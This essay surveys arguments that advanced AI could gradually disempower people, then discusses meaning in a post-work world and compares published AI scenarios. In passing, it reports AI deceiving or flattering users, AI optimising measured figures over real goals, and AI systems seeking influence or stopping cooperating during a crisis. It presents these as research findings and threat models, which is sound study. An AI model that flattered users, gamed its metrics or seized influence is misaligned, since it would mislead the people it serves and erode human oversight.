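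Being needed protects people when they can withhold what others need, by striking, moving away or refusing to fight. Plantation owners in the American South needed enslaved workers badly, but this gave those workers very little protection. AI would take the bargaining power that comes from withholding away from those who have it. Law, custom and other people's sympathy also protect people, so they would not necessarily lose all protection.

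### The economy, culture and the state

Businesses produce what buyers will pay for, so a landowner will usually build flats only if tenants can outbid a data centre for the site. As long as most income goes to workers, most of the economy produces what workers want. If wages collapse, as they do in some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, most of it will produce what the owners of capital want, or what the AI systems spending on their behalf have been told to buy.

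Culture undergoes a kind of natural selection, in which customs that left a group hungry or childless have tended to disappear along with the group. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the mid-19th century and have only a handful today. If AI systems ran such a sect's farms, wrote its hymns and found its recruits online, it could prosper and spread with hardly any members. AI could therefore allow cultures that are bad for people to survive.

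*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes critical of most of the argument, accepts this point about culture. But it argues that people would still choose what to watch and read, and that if AI-made content harmed some of them, others would notice and copy those who were doing well. Something like this happened with cigarettes. Researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in recent years. That supports the reply, but the correction took decades, and AI-made content could be adapted to keep its audience much more often than cigarettes were.

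States need people's taxes and obedience. Kulveit told CBS News that states which no longer need their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers are less likely to be democratic. The need for obedience matters most in a crisis. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, they failed partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. An automated unit would refuse such an order only if someone had designed it to, and the people giving the order might have bought the unit.

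### Getting richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks even if they are getting richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they also become unable to secure what they need. Suppose a woman's savings earn 5% a year while AI makes the economy grow by 20% a year. After 30 years she is 4.3 times as rich, but the economy is 237 times as large, so her share of it is under 2% of what it was. If machines make everything she buys, she lives far better than before. But if the rent on her flat has risen as fast as the economy, because the land is in demand for data centres, her savings will pay for less than 2% of the space they once did.

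Relative disempowerment alone may not be so bad, as long as the powerful keep their promises. Belgium has had much stronger neighbours since it became independent in 1830, and for most of that time its people have lived well. But Germany invaded in 1914 and 1940, although Belgium was neutral both times.

If AI lowers wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden of protecting people onto the state. Employers would no longer need citizens' work, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Citizens would rely on the government for their income, and the government would raise its revenue from perhaps 20 companies instead of tens of millions of workers. If the companies' interests conflicted with the citizens', the government would have more to lose by offending the companies. Citizens could protect their income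 as long as their votes counted, but nobody would have an economic reason to make sure that they did.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a way round this. The state would tax AI and give everyone the money, but require them to invest it and spend only the yearly return. Eventually everyone would have an income that did not depend on new payments. Shares are easier to defend than benefits, but governments sometimes seize property. In 2008 Argentina's government took over more than $20 billion in private pension accounts and gave the holders claims on the state pension instead, even though it still needed its citizens as workers and taxpayers.

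### Earlier versions of the argument

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), which Kulveit and colleagues discuss, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control. He argued that training works best when success can be measured, so AI will become better at raising the figures than at achieving what the figures are meant to measure. For example, a police force could cut reported crime by making crime harder to report. At first people's lives would improve along with the figures. Later only the figures would improve, and by then people would understand too little to fix the problem. Christiano also described a sudden loss of control, in which AI systems that had learned to seek influence stop cooperating during a crisis.

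Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, emphasised competition. In what she called the "obsolescence regime", a company whose managers make their own decisions loses to one that leaves decisions to AI, and a country with human generals loses to one with AI generals. *When artificial agents begin to outperform us* explores her idea by simulating 157,000 artificial agents of four kinds, including cooperators and free riders. Under severe stress the agents' strategies became more alike, which the simulation's designer takes as a warning about human judgement. The result is only an analogy, because none of the agents represents a person whom the others could replace.

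The "intelligence curse" essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) are named after the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. The series includes a modified version of *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which argues that when AI replaces labour, factories, data centres and other capital become more important relative to people. Society then has less incentive to care about people, and those who already hold power become more effective and harder to remove. The essay discusses the prospects for social change as well as inequality. A poor but talented person can now gain influence by doing something that others need, but she loses this usual route if nobody needs what she can do.

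Christiano's slow ending requires AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

### Would a faithful AI for everyone be enough?

Several AI safety researchers doubt this claim. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a reader agrees with Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger that gradual disempowerment is a problem but not by itself a threat to humanity's existence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing scenarios either require misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. If every person had an AI system that served her faithfully, it could manage her money, warn her when she was losing influence and negotiate for her.

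It could probably do the first of these well. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and AI-run organisations with no human owners hold the remaining 1%. All capital earns 10% a year, but people spend three points of that on living, while the organisations reinvest everything. The organisations would own about 4% after 50 years and about 14% after a century. A tax that took three points of the organisations' return would stop this slow loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also points out that competition alone gives nobody a reason to let AI systems own property, because a person can compete by having AI systems earn money for her.

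The calculation assumes her investments keep pace with the market. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital would not save people from disempowerment, because it is hard to keep one's share of a fast-changing economy. An English family that owned good farmland in 1800 was rich, but it had to buy into railways and factories to stay as rich relative to others. A faithful AI system would advise her to buy shares in the new companies, but their founders may not sell any to the public until most of the growth is over.

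A warning helps only if the person listens. People may prefer an assistant that tells them all is well, and companies would then have a reason to sell it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to the conversations most likely to disempower them, which suggests that this danger is real. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, trying to make the best case for the risk of disempowerment, imagines developers who could build truthful AI but stop selling it because it makes them look bad. It then questions this scenario, because employees would still want the truth and an AI that is honest wherever someone can check might also be honest elsewhere.

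Negotiation is harder still, because solving a problem such as a race to remove human oversight requires nearly everyone to agree. If nine companies out of ten follow their assistants' advice and sign an agreement, the tenth gains customers from them. Many of the most powerful AI systems will also not work for individuals. A system that faithfully serves a defence ministry advances the ministry's aims, which may include relying less on people who can refuse its orders.

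Faithful AI would make it much less likely that humanity as a whole lost its influence, but it would do less for people who own little and work for no one important.

### Machines in charge, or their owners

Marginalisation would feel much the same to most people whether AI systems or 500 shareholders made the decisions, but the causes and remedies would differ. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that everyone losing power even though researchers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. The number is a guess by a writer who spent a couple of days on the paper, but the reasoning behind it is worth considering.

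Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most important governments. If AI is aligned, they can ask it whether they will lose power on their present course, and they have strong reason to want an honest answer. They therefore seem unlikely to compete so fiercely that they all lose control. The companies' owners may not need a coup or any other illegal act to end up in power, because letting markets take their course would disempower everyone else.

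But the group could include hundreds of executives, officials and large shareholders, some of whom hate one another. They might believe in successionism, the view that AI deserves to inherit the world, which would conveniently justify whatever made them money. Because they would stay rich either way, they might not try very hard to prevent the loss.

If AI systems are taking over from everybody, it makes sense to forbid them to own property and to require human approval of important decisions. These rules would not help much if a few owners of AI are taking over from everyone else, because the owners are human and would give the approval themselves. Breaking up monopolies, taxing profits and spreading the ownership of AI companies would do more in that case. Rule by a few people might be better than rule by AI systems with goals that nobody shares, since people can change their minds and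 eventually die. But owners with AI systems that obey them would need no one else's cooperation, and could pass the systems on to their heirs.

### Oil states and paper rights

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work or taxes. Political scientists call them rentier states because they are funded mainly by rents, such as the profit from selling oil. Kulveit compares a future state run on AI to them, and told CBS News that rentier states tend to be authoritarian. Norway is a counterexample.

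| | Government when oil revenue began | Do most people live comfortably? | Can voters remove the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Democracy | Yes | Yes |
| Kuwait | Monarchy under British protection | Most citizens, but many migrant workers do not | No |
| Equatorial Guinea | Dictatorship | No | No |

Kuwait comes closest to relative disempowerment. Its citizens pay no income tax, and many have secure government jobs, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Equatorial Guinea is closer to absolute disempowerment, because most of its people stayed poor while oil gave the country one of the highest average incomes in Africa.

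Three countries are too few to show whether oil causes dictatorship. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-exporting countries tended to be less democratic than others, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, reported in 2011 that becoming more dependent on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Perhaps oil mostly helps whatever government is already in place to survive. That would fit Norway, which was a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969. It would also mean that countries should strengthen their institutions before AI revenue arrives.

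Norway is also a weaker counterexample than it looks. It has saved much of its oil money in a fund worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each resident. The fund pays for about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget, so the state still relies heavily on taxing people who work and spend. It also needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a windfall honestly while it needs its citizens' taxes and work, but there is no example yet of a democracy that doesn't need them.

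Written rights give some protection, but they can fail when their holders have no power to defend them. The Fifteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, but the number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state adopted rules designed to exclude them. Landowners needed these men's work throughout. The men lost the vote because they could not enforce their right to it, and the federal government, which could have, chose not to.

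People may keep their property rights a little longer than the vote, because the owners of AI companies also rely on property rights. A rule that let the government take a pensioner's shares could let it take theirs too. But these owners could keep strong protection for company founders while supporting a tax on small savings or a law that shares below a certain value carry no votes.

### Would people notice and fight back?

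Gradual disempowerment is slow, so people have time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives this as a reason to put off work on the problem, since people will understand it better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them. A coup or a takeover by AI might leave no time at all. This is a fair point about priorities, but some warning signs could arrive late. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, for example, wages rise slightly and then collapse.

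*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) makes the fullest case that people would resist. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios treat the public as "relatively static onlookers" and include only feedback loops that make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues do mention revolt, but they expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it, and in the extreme version of their scenario people end up like "cattle in an industrial farm".

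Jedlička describes several ways events could go differently. People act on what they believe is happening, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Widespread fear of disempowerment could also lead people to organise against it and so prevent it. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which anticipation of advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development, which could happen before the technology arrives.

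He also expects regions to diverge. The European Union regulates markets heavily and has strong social protection, China's ruling party controls companies and public debate, and the United States leaves more to business. Within countries, he imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, opposing people who have lost theirs. A single global slide into disempowerment would have to happen despite all of these differences.

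Jedlička cites past and present resistance as evidence. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to corrupt the data companies use to train AI. Film and television writers struck in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use.

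These examples show that people resist, but not that resistance works at every stage. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The writers won after 148 days because studios needed scripts, and few people thought AI could write them. If AI could have, the studios might have held out longer. Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies all rely on the bargaining power that AI would remove. According to a paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, summarised in *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, people who delegate more also lose the abilities they would need to resist. Resistance is therefore much more likely to succeed early, when many people may not yet see a reason for it.

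Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt may strengthen those in power, that disempowerment could proceed roughly as described for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that societies may be less lucky with AI than with earlier technologies. He does not say which conditions make one path more likely than another. His critique is a good reason to reject the idea that disempowerment could only happen smoothly, but it leaves open how the conflicts would end. Kulveit and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

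Even if people in every country wanted to slow down, their governments would have to trust one another. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they probably could, because they would face the same choice every year and could punish a cheat. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year if both hold back, and 1 a year if both race. If one cheats, it gains 5 that year, but both race from then on. The cheat gains an extra 2 once and loses 2 in every later year, so a patient government would keep the agreement.

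This reasoning fails if a single year's lead gives the country that cheats a permanent advantage, since the other country never gets the chance to punish it. Cheating may also be hard to detect. To verify a rival's AI, a country might need to send in its own AI to examine the rival's code and training data. The rival would refuse to admit an AI that it had not examined itself, for fear that the AI would take secrets home.

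### Measuring and slowing the loss

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to measure human influence in the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, they could track the share of national income that goes to AI systems and how much these systems spend without supervision. In culture, they could track how much popular content AI makes and how attached people become to AI companions. For the state, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex laws become and AI's role in drafting policy and in the security forces. RAND's count of who belongs to decisive coalitions would complement these measures. CBS News suggests recording which jobs AI takes over.

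Most of these figures can mislead. Laws were hard to understand long before AI, and people may watch AI-made films because they like them. A more direct test would compare surveys of public opinion with the policies that follow, to see whether governments still do what citizens want. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this for 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s. They found that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for the preferences of rich people and organised interest groups. Critics replied that average and rich Americans wanted the same thing on most of the issues, so average citizens still usually got their way.

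*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues' framework assumes present societies are aligned enough for people to correct mistakes. If they have overestimated this alignment, their proposals have a weaker basis than they think. For example, a country whose elections barely affect policy today cannot count on elections to limit AI in the future.

Their proposals include limits on how much AI systems may decide alone and on what property they may own, and taxes on AI revenue to support people. They want faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. They also call for research on keeping a whole society aligned with its members, which they regard as a separate problem from aligning a single AI system.

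Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that companies should deliberately add "strategic friction", meaning points in a process where a person has to take part. That would keep people in practice and make them notice problems. It would also make a company's products slightly more expensive than its rivals', so it would last only if the rivals had to do the same.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to the aim of keeping people in charge, because if AI systems are better informed and less selfish than people, this could be like letting a ten-year-old make important decisions. The comparison works for a single decision, such as which drug to approve, but less well for deciding who should be in charge, because people would have to judge whether AI deserves that role, and a child doesn't have to judge this about his parents. People could hand over many decisions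 to AI and keep the power to take them back.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomes their paper and agrees. He knows of no good solution and thinks all the known options seem horrible. Part of the difficulty is that nearly every proposal puts whoever adopts it first at a disadvantage. A country that taxes its AI companies may lose them to another, and an army that keeps soldiers who can refuse orders may be slower than one without them. Any workable plan would have to give rivals a reason to accept the same limits while their own citizens could still demand those limits.

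## A good life without needed work

Suppose rival countries did agree on limits, and the limits held. AI is safe, everyone has an ample income without wages, and votes still decide how each country is run. Machines do every job better than people, so nobody needs anyone else's labour. Much of people's fear of losing their economic role is a fear of poverty and powerlessness, and in this world they suffer neither. Would their lives still lack something?

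### Keynes's permanent problem

The British economist John Maynard Keynes considered a milder version of this question in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during the Depression. He thought the slump would pass, and that within a century people in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times better off. He divided needs into those people feel whatever their neighbours have, such as hunger, and those that come from wanting to outdo their neighbours. The second kind might have no limit, but he expected people to satisfy the first kind fairly soon and turn to other things. Humanity would then face its "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom to live well.

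Keynes viewed the end of needed work with some dread. He thought evolution had fitted people for the struggle to survive, and he feared a general nervous breakdown once that struggle ended. As evidence, he pointed to the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to cook, clean and mend but had found nothing they enjoyed more. He also thought that most rich people without "associations or duties or ties" had "failed disastrously" to find a good use for their freedom from work. He proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, which he thought would satisfy most people's urge to work.

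With four years left, the fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted for 2030 has not arrived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, interviewed in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), guesses that people work about 25% less than they did in Keynes's time. In his account, they took most of the gains as extra consumption, much of it to compete with one another. If one billionaire owns a 200-metre yacht and another builds one of 210 metres, the first will want a longer one, and economic growth cannot give both the longest. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* instead attributes the long hours to the well-off taking most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. Both explanations could be partly right. If rivalry is the main cause, sharing income more evenly would not shorten the working week much.

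Neither explanation would keep people at work in a fully automated economy. As Bostrom points out, a man may still want a longer yacht, but he cannot earn one by working if machines do every job better and more cheaply. AI could therefore bring the leisure that economic growth did not.

### Losing the job and losing the point

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world", where human effort serves no practical purpose. In a review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains its central distinction between "shallow redundancy", where there are no jobs for people, and "deep redundancy", where almost everything people do, even for themselves, has no practical point.

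A retired accountant who is learning Italian to talk to her neighbours in Tuscany has no job, but she still has to study, because nobody can learn the language for her. Under deep redundancy, a machine could edit her brain overnight and she would wake up speaking Italian. Bostrom also imagines tiny robots that exercise people's muscles while they sleep. These technologies may never exist, but a weaker form of the problem does not require them. Someone who enjoys planning her garden may enjoy it less once an AI system can produce a better plan in a second.

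Bostrom regards shallow redundancy as the easier problem. His answer is a culture of leisure, in which people learn to enjoy things like conversation, nature, sport and the arts. Deep redundancy worries him more because it would remove daily necessities, such as paying the rent, that give life its shape much as an exoskeleton holds an insect's soft body together.

Bostrom replies by adding one good thing at a time to an otherwise empty life. It could contain far more pleasure than people have now, and he thinks critics dismiss pleasure too quickly. The pleasure could come from beauty or understanding rather than from a drug. People could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do, or have real purposes that come from other people. If a man cares about his sister and she wants him to speak at her wedding, he has to write the speech himself, because a better one from a machine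 would not be what she asked for. Similarly, robots that performed a family's rituals would not be continuing its traditions. Bostrom suspects that many such "quiet values" exist and that urgent needs keep people from noticing them, as daylight keeps people from seeing the stars.

Arena Magazine describes one of these ideas as the "gift of purpose", in which a friend requires something of you personally. In the wedding example, the sister really does want her brother's speech. If she asked for it only to keep him busy, and he found out, it would become a chore and he would probably resent her. So people cannot create such purposes at will, and they would have fewer of them if they stopped caring who did things for them. Bostrom does not know whether people who grow up with charming AI companions will still want each other's company, or whether they would be wrong not to.

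The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value. Bostrom accepts that life in a solved world would fail this test, but asks why loving and appreciating what is good would not be enough. Hammerton finds this suggestion plausible but says Bostrom does not defend it. He also objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh more pleasure against less meaning, which readers would need to know to decide whether the exchange is worth it.

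Others doubt that such a world is possible. The writer Calum Chace expects every solved problem to reveal new ones, as has happened so far. That may be true, but new problems give people something to do only if AI cannot solve those too. Arena Magazine objects that people who lived to see such a world would want to change themselves and would soon not be human in any familiar sense. If so, arguments about what we would find meaningful there may have little bearing on them. Those arguments would still matter to the people who have to decide whether to move toward such a world.

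### Would people play games?

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave a more definite answer in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue led by the insect from Aesop's fable who played all summer while the ant worked. In Suits's utopia, machines grant every wish, so a person who wants a house only has to think of it. People would have nothing left to do but play games, and Suits thought this was the ideal existence.

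In his half of *Games and the Good*, a paper with Tasioulas, the philosopher Thomas Hurka explains what Suits meant by a game. A game needs a goal that makes sense outside it, such as getting a ball into a hole, and rules that forbid the easiest way of reaching that goal. The players must also accept the rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who owns a harvesting machine but harvests by hand for the challenge is playing a game, while one who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine is not. People in Suits's utopia could therefore build houses or do science, as long as they did it for the difficulty.

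An amateur runner already works hard at something no one needs her to do. She trains all year to run a marathon in under four hours, although she could drive the distance in half an hour. Machines have been faster than runners since the early railways, and this doesn't make her running less worthwhile. Hurka thinks that her running is good because difficult activities are worthwhile in themselves, and because it is also good to love them for their difficulty.

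Hurka illustrates the value of difficulty with a simple model. Suppose the runner's finishing time depends on endurance and pace, and each of those depends on two smaller goals, making seven goals in all. Each goal she achieves scores one point, plus one for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. The four smallest goals score 1 each, endurance and pace score 3 each, and the marathon scores 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated goals would score only 7. If she misses her four-hour target by a minute, she loses the marathon's 7 points but keeps the other 10. The numbers are only illustrative, but the model explains why a complicated project can be worth more than many small successes, even if its final goal is trivial.

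The runner would still have to refuse some help. If an overnight treatment could give her a marathon runner's body, she would need a rule against it, much as she already has one against taking the bus. Without the rule, her only reason to train would be that she enjoyed it.

Games suit the runner better than they suited Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, recount that he retired in November 2019, more than three years after the program AlphaGo beat him four games to one. He said that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. One player proves little, and professional chess has continued since machines beat its best players. But Lee had wanted to be the best there was, while the runner only wanted to be faster than she was the year before.

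Another objection is that nobody can say what games people would play in a utopia. Christopher Yorke makes this argument, which John Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway, reconstructs on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). Suits feared that people would get bored and wanted them to start designing better games now. Yorke argues that Suits's own conditions rule out most existing games. Boxing harms people, and Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, requires lying. Noughts and crosses is boring once a player knows the solution, and people with endless time might even exhaust chess.

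Danaher replies that boxing would do no lasting harm if medicine could repair every injury, and that bluffing in Diplomacy isn't really lying, because no player expects the truth. A game that becomes boring can still fill some years before people move on to another. A machine's solution to a game may also be too complicated for any person to learn. These replies seem right. Danaher is less confident that people would relax and enjoy the games. He suspects that once they had food and shelter, they would pursue status, Keynes's second kind of need, just as urgently. A society where games are the only way to win respect could be harsh for anyone who is bad at them.

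Hurka accepts that games are good but doesn't think they are the best thing in life. He compares winning a chess tournament with an equally difficult political campaign that frees a nation. The campaign is the greater achievement because its result is good. In Suits's utopia people could go through the motions of farming or medicine, but anyone they fed or cured would have been fed or cured anyway. Danaher and Nyholm reach a similar view. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, how far the person caused it, how much effort and sacrifice it took, and whether she chose it freely. The farmer with a machine in his barn does as well as any farmer by the last three standards but fails the first, since the grain would have existed anyway.

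That loss is real, but it isn't a reason to prevent the utopia. Hurka cites the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation that the best possible world could contain no compassion for real pain, although such compassion is very good. Nobody would injure people to give others a chance to be kind. Likewise, it would be monstrous to preserve a disease so that doctors could keep curing it.

### Virtual worlds and the experience machine

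Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work, roughly what people do for pay, is bad for most people most of the time, and that societies should hurry to automate it. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) notes that a basic income could make up for the lost pay, but not automatically for the lost meaning. Danaher also thinks that automating the rest of life threatens people in five ways: it gets in the way of achievement, makes the world harder to understand, captures attention, allows manipulation, and turns people into recipients of benefits who no longer act for themselves.

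Danaher considers two responses. In the "cyborg utopia", people merge with technology to stay relevant in the ordinary world. This would preserve the value of being useful, but Danaher doubts that it is practical or as attractive as it sounds. Brain implants have so far developed much more slowly than AI. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people stop competing with machines and pursue games and other projects in worlds that technology sustains for them. According to *Automation and Utopia*, Vector's review of the book, Danaher expects this to protect people's agency, suit many ideas of a good life and remain stable.

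A life without needed work sounds like the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine stimulates a person's brain so that she enjoys whatever she likes, such as curing cancer or climbing Everest, while she just lies there. Nozick used it against the view that only pleasure matters, since most people feel that something would be missing. Hurka thinks she would lack a connection to reality, because she believes false things about her life and never achieves any of her goals.

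The comparison is weaker than it looks. Two friends who play chess online are really playing, the winner has really won, and neither has a false belief about the game. Danaher's virtual worlds can pass Hurka's test as long as the people in them know where they are and can really fail. A world where opponents secretly adjust their play so that the user always narrowly wins would not pass, although it might feel better. An AI system that designed people's challenges to keep them happy would have some reason to build a world like that.

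A more practical problem is who controls the virtual worlds. Danaher recommends them partly as an escape from manipulation and passivity, but whoever runs them can see everything the users do and can change the rules overnight. The virtual utopia solves the problem of achievement fairly well, but it could make the other four threats worse unless its inhabitants control it, which they would have to do from outside the game.

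Danaher's case for leaving work is stronger if the remaining jobs offer little chance to achieve anything. In some automated workplaces, an AI system would design the product and people would only follow its instructions. Danaher and Nyholm point out that these workers would have little to be proud of. A runner would achieve more than they do, even though nobody needs the running.

### The parent and the citizen

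Suppose a mother can teach her daughter to read in a year, but an AI tutor can do it in four months and the girl enjoys it more. If the mother insists on teaching her anyway, the daughter is worse off, so a decent parent will give up the achievement of teaching her child to read.

A mother whose daughter has an AI tutor does not have to give up being a parent. Rousse, who argues that relying on AI could weaken people's capacity to care, draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's work on caregiving. A good caregiver supports the child's growing ability to act for herself rather than aiming for a particular result, and reading is a small part of that. The daughter may also want her mother to read to her at bedtime, even though the machine does the voices better. Reading to her is then a real purpose in Bostrom's sense, and no tutor can take it over while the girl still wants her mother to do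 it.

A mother whose family no longer needs her may still be wanted. Being wanted is arguably better, since nobody wants to be loved for her usefulness, but it is less secure. A farming family that needs every hand at harvest will put up with a dull and irritable uncle, and may grow fond of him over the years. If nobody needs his help, he has to rely on being good company. No longer being needed might therefore hardly affect charming people with close families, but be very hard on those who now get most of their human contact through being useful.

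If a citizen has an AI adviser that always correctly identifies which vote would serve her values, it would be perverse for her to vote worse on purpose. Whether she loses anything by following its advice depends on the question. If she wants hospitals to have more money, which tax will raise it is a factual matter, and she loses no more by following good advice than by taking the right antibiotic. But she may have no settled view on whether her country should send settlers to other planets or let people edit their children's minds, and then the adviser has no view of hers on which to base its advice.

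Rousse argues that people form their values by practising the skills of care, and that what they value may change as they live out a commitment, so a machine can't treat values as fixed objects to collect and then apply. He warns against systems that hold people rigidly to what they said in the past. If everyone's AI adviser learned their values in 2035 and everyone voted as it advised, the country could still be acting on the opinions of 2035 half a century later, even though each vote matched the values the adviser had learned.

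This argument is strongest where no option is best until someone commits to one, as in choosing whom to marry or what to devote one's life to. It does not justify a doctor hiding the best treatment so that the patient can practise commitment. Rousse also concedes that care is morally neutral. Members of a drug cartel care a great deal about their business, so more care does not always make the world better. He thinks designers should ask whether a system helps a person work out her concern or works it out for her. For example, an adviser could ask the citizen what worries her about the settlers and show her the strongest arguments on each side before recommending anything.

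Games support care less than they support achievement. The rules define exactly what counts as success, so a runner doesn't have to decide what is worth wanting while she is running. She has to decide that when an injury ends her racing and she must choose whether to coach, take up something else or dwell on the loss.

Shaping the future differs from achievement and from being needed because it depends on having authority, not on being better than a machine. A people loses a great deal by handing over all its votes, even though a single citizen loses little by handing over hers. Bostrom says somebody will eventually have to decide what kind of future people want. Even if AI could do everything else, that would be real work for people, provided they had not already lost their say in the decision.

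### People who already live without needed work

Keynes looked to the idle rich, and Danaher to the very rich, for clues about how life without scarcity might go, but they reach different conclusions. Neither offers measurements, and Keynes was generalising about people he had met or heard of. Researchers can study larger groups who live without having to work, but each group differs from the people in a solved world in some important way.

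| Group | What they have in common with people nobody needs | Why they are an imperfect guide |
|---|---|---|
| Retired people | They have an income without a job | Most can look back on a career, and many help to raise grandchildren |
| Unemployed people | Nobody is paying for their work | They usually lose income and standing too, while their friends go to work |
| Heirs | They never had to earn a living | Their money gives them influence, and other people want it |
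| People in cash-transfer trials | They receive money without having to work for it | The payments are usually modest and stop after a few years, so few people could sensibly plan a life around them |

Comparing unemployed people with workers would probably make life without work look worse than it need be, because the comparison would include the harm of poverty and shame. Comparing retired people with workers could make it look better, because retirees have already had whatever benefits they got from work. Illness also pushes some people into retirement, which complicates the comparison. Large lottery prizes avoid part of the problem because chance decides who wins, so researchers can compare people who won a lot with people who won a little. But even a winner who quits her job knows she could be useful again if she chose, which would not be true of anyone under deep redundancy.

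Keynes's remark about duties and ties suggests a more useful experiment. Suppose 600 newly retired people agreed to be assigned by lottery to one of three equal groups. The first would help at a food bank for two mornings a week, the second would join a running club for the same number of hours, and the third would be offered nothing until the following year. If the runners did as well as the volunteers, company and routine would seem to matter more than being needed. If the volunteers did better, Suits's utopia would face a more serious objection than its defenders think.

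Even that experiment would involve people who grew up expecting to work. Keynes thought people had been trained for too long "to strive and not to enjoy", and he hoped later generations would manage better. Children who never expected their work to be needed might find a life of games and friendship natural. They might also find it harder than their grandparents did, because they would have no memory of being useful.

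## How published scenarios describe people's place

A child born in 2026 will probably look for a first full-time job in the 2040s, about ten years after most published AI scenarios end. Those scenarios still describe who is in charge, what people can do and whether anyone pays them for it, so their answers can be compared.

This section compares four sets of scenarios. The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve outcomes in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), some of which could last thousands of years. The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, wrote five narratives that end in 2030. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wrote five storylines with two endings each, nearly all of which stop by 2032. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, sketched two futures for 2035.

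### From uncertainties to stories

Scenario planners usually start with the factors that matter most and that they know least about. For the 2023 first version of the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), officials worked with more than 70 experts and settled on five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. Each had two extreme outcomes, giving 32 combinations. The team removed the inconsistent combinations, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The team then wrote a narrative for each.

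The 2026 edition scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. Reviewers had pointed out that using AI widely and losing jobs to it are different things, so the team separated them. Even in a scenario that scores 1 for capability, the AI of 2030 is much better than today's.

CFG's *The future of AI* came out of a similar process. The team listed 25 factors and kept nine that it judged important and largely independent, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 possible sets of answers. It removed sets that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. CFG concedes that people differ about what is plausible.

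CFG left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought policymakers would learn more from scenarios with misuse, not because it thought these futures unlikely. The number of bad futures in a set of scenarios chosen this way therefore doesn't show how likely a bad future is.

CFG also dropped job loss from its nine factors, reasoning that it depends mostly on how autonomous AI becomes. That is reasonable in a study of AI, but it treats people's work as a by-product of the technology. Neither organisation made people's skills one of its main uncertainties.

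### Futures without a timetable

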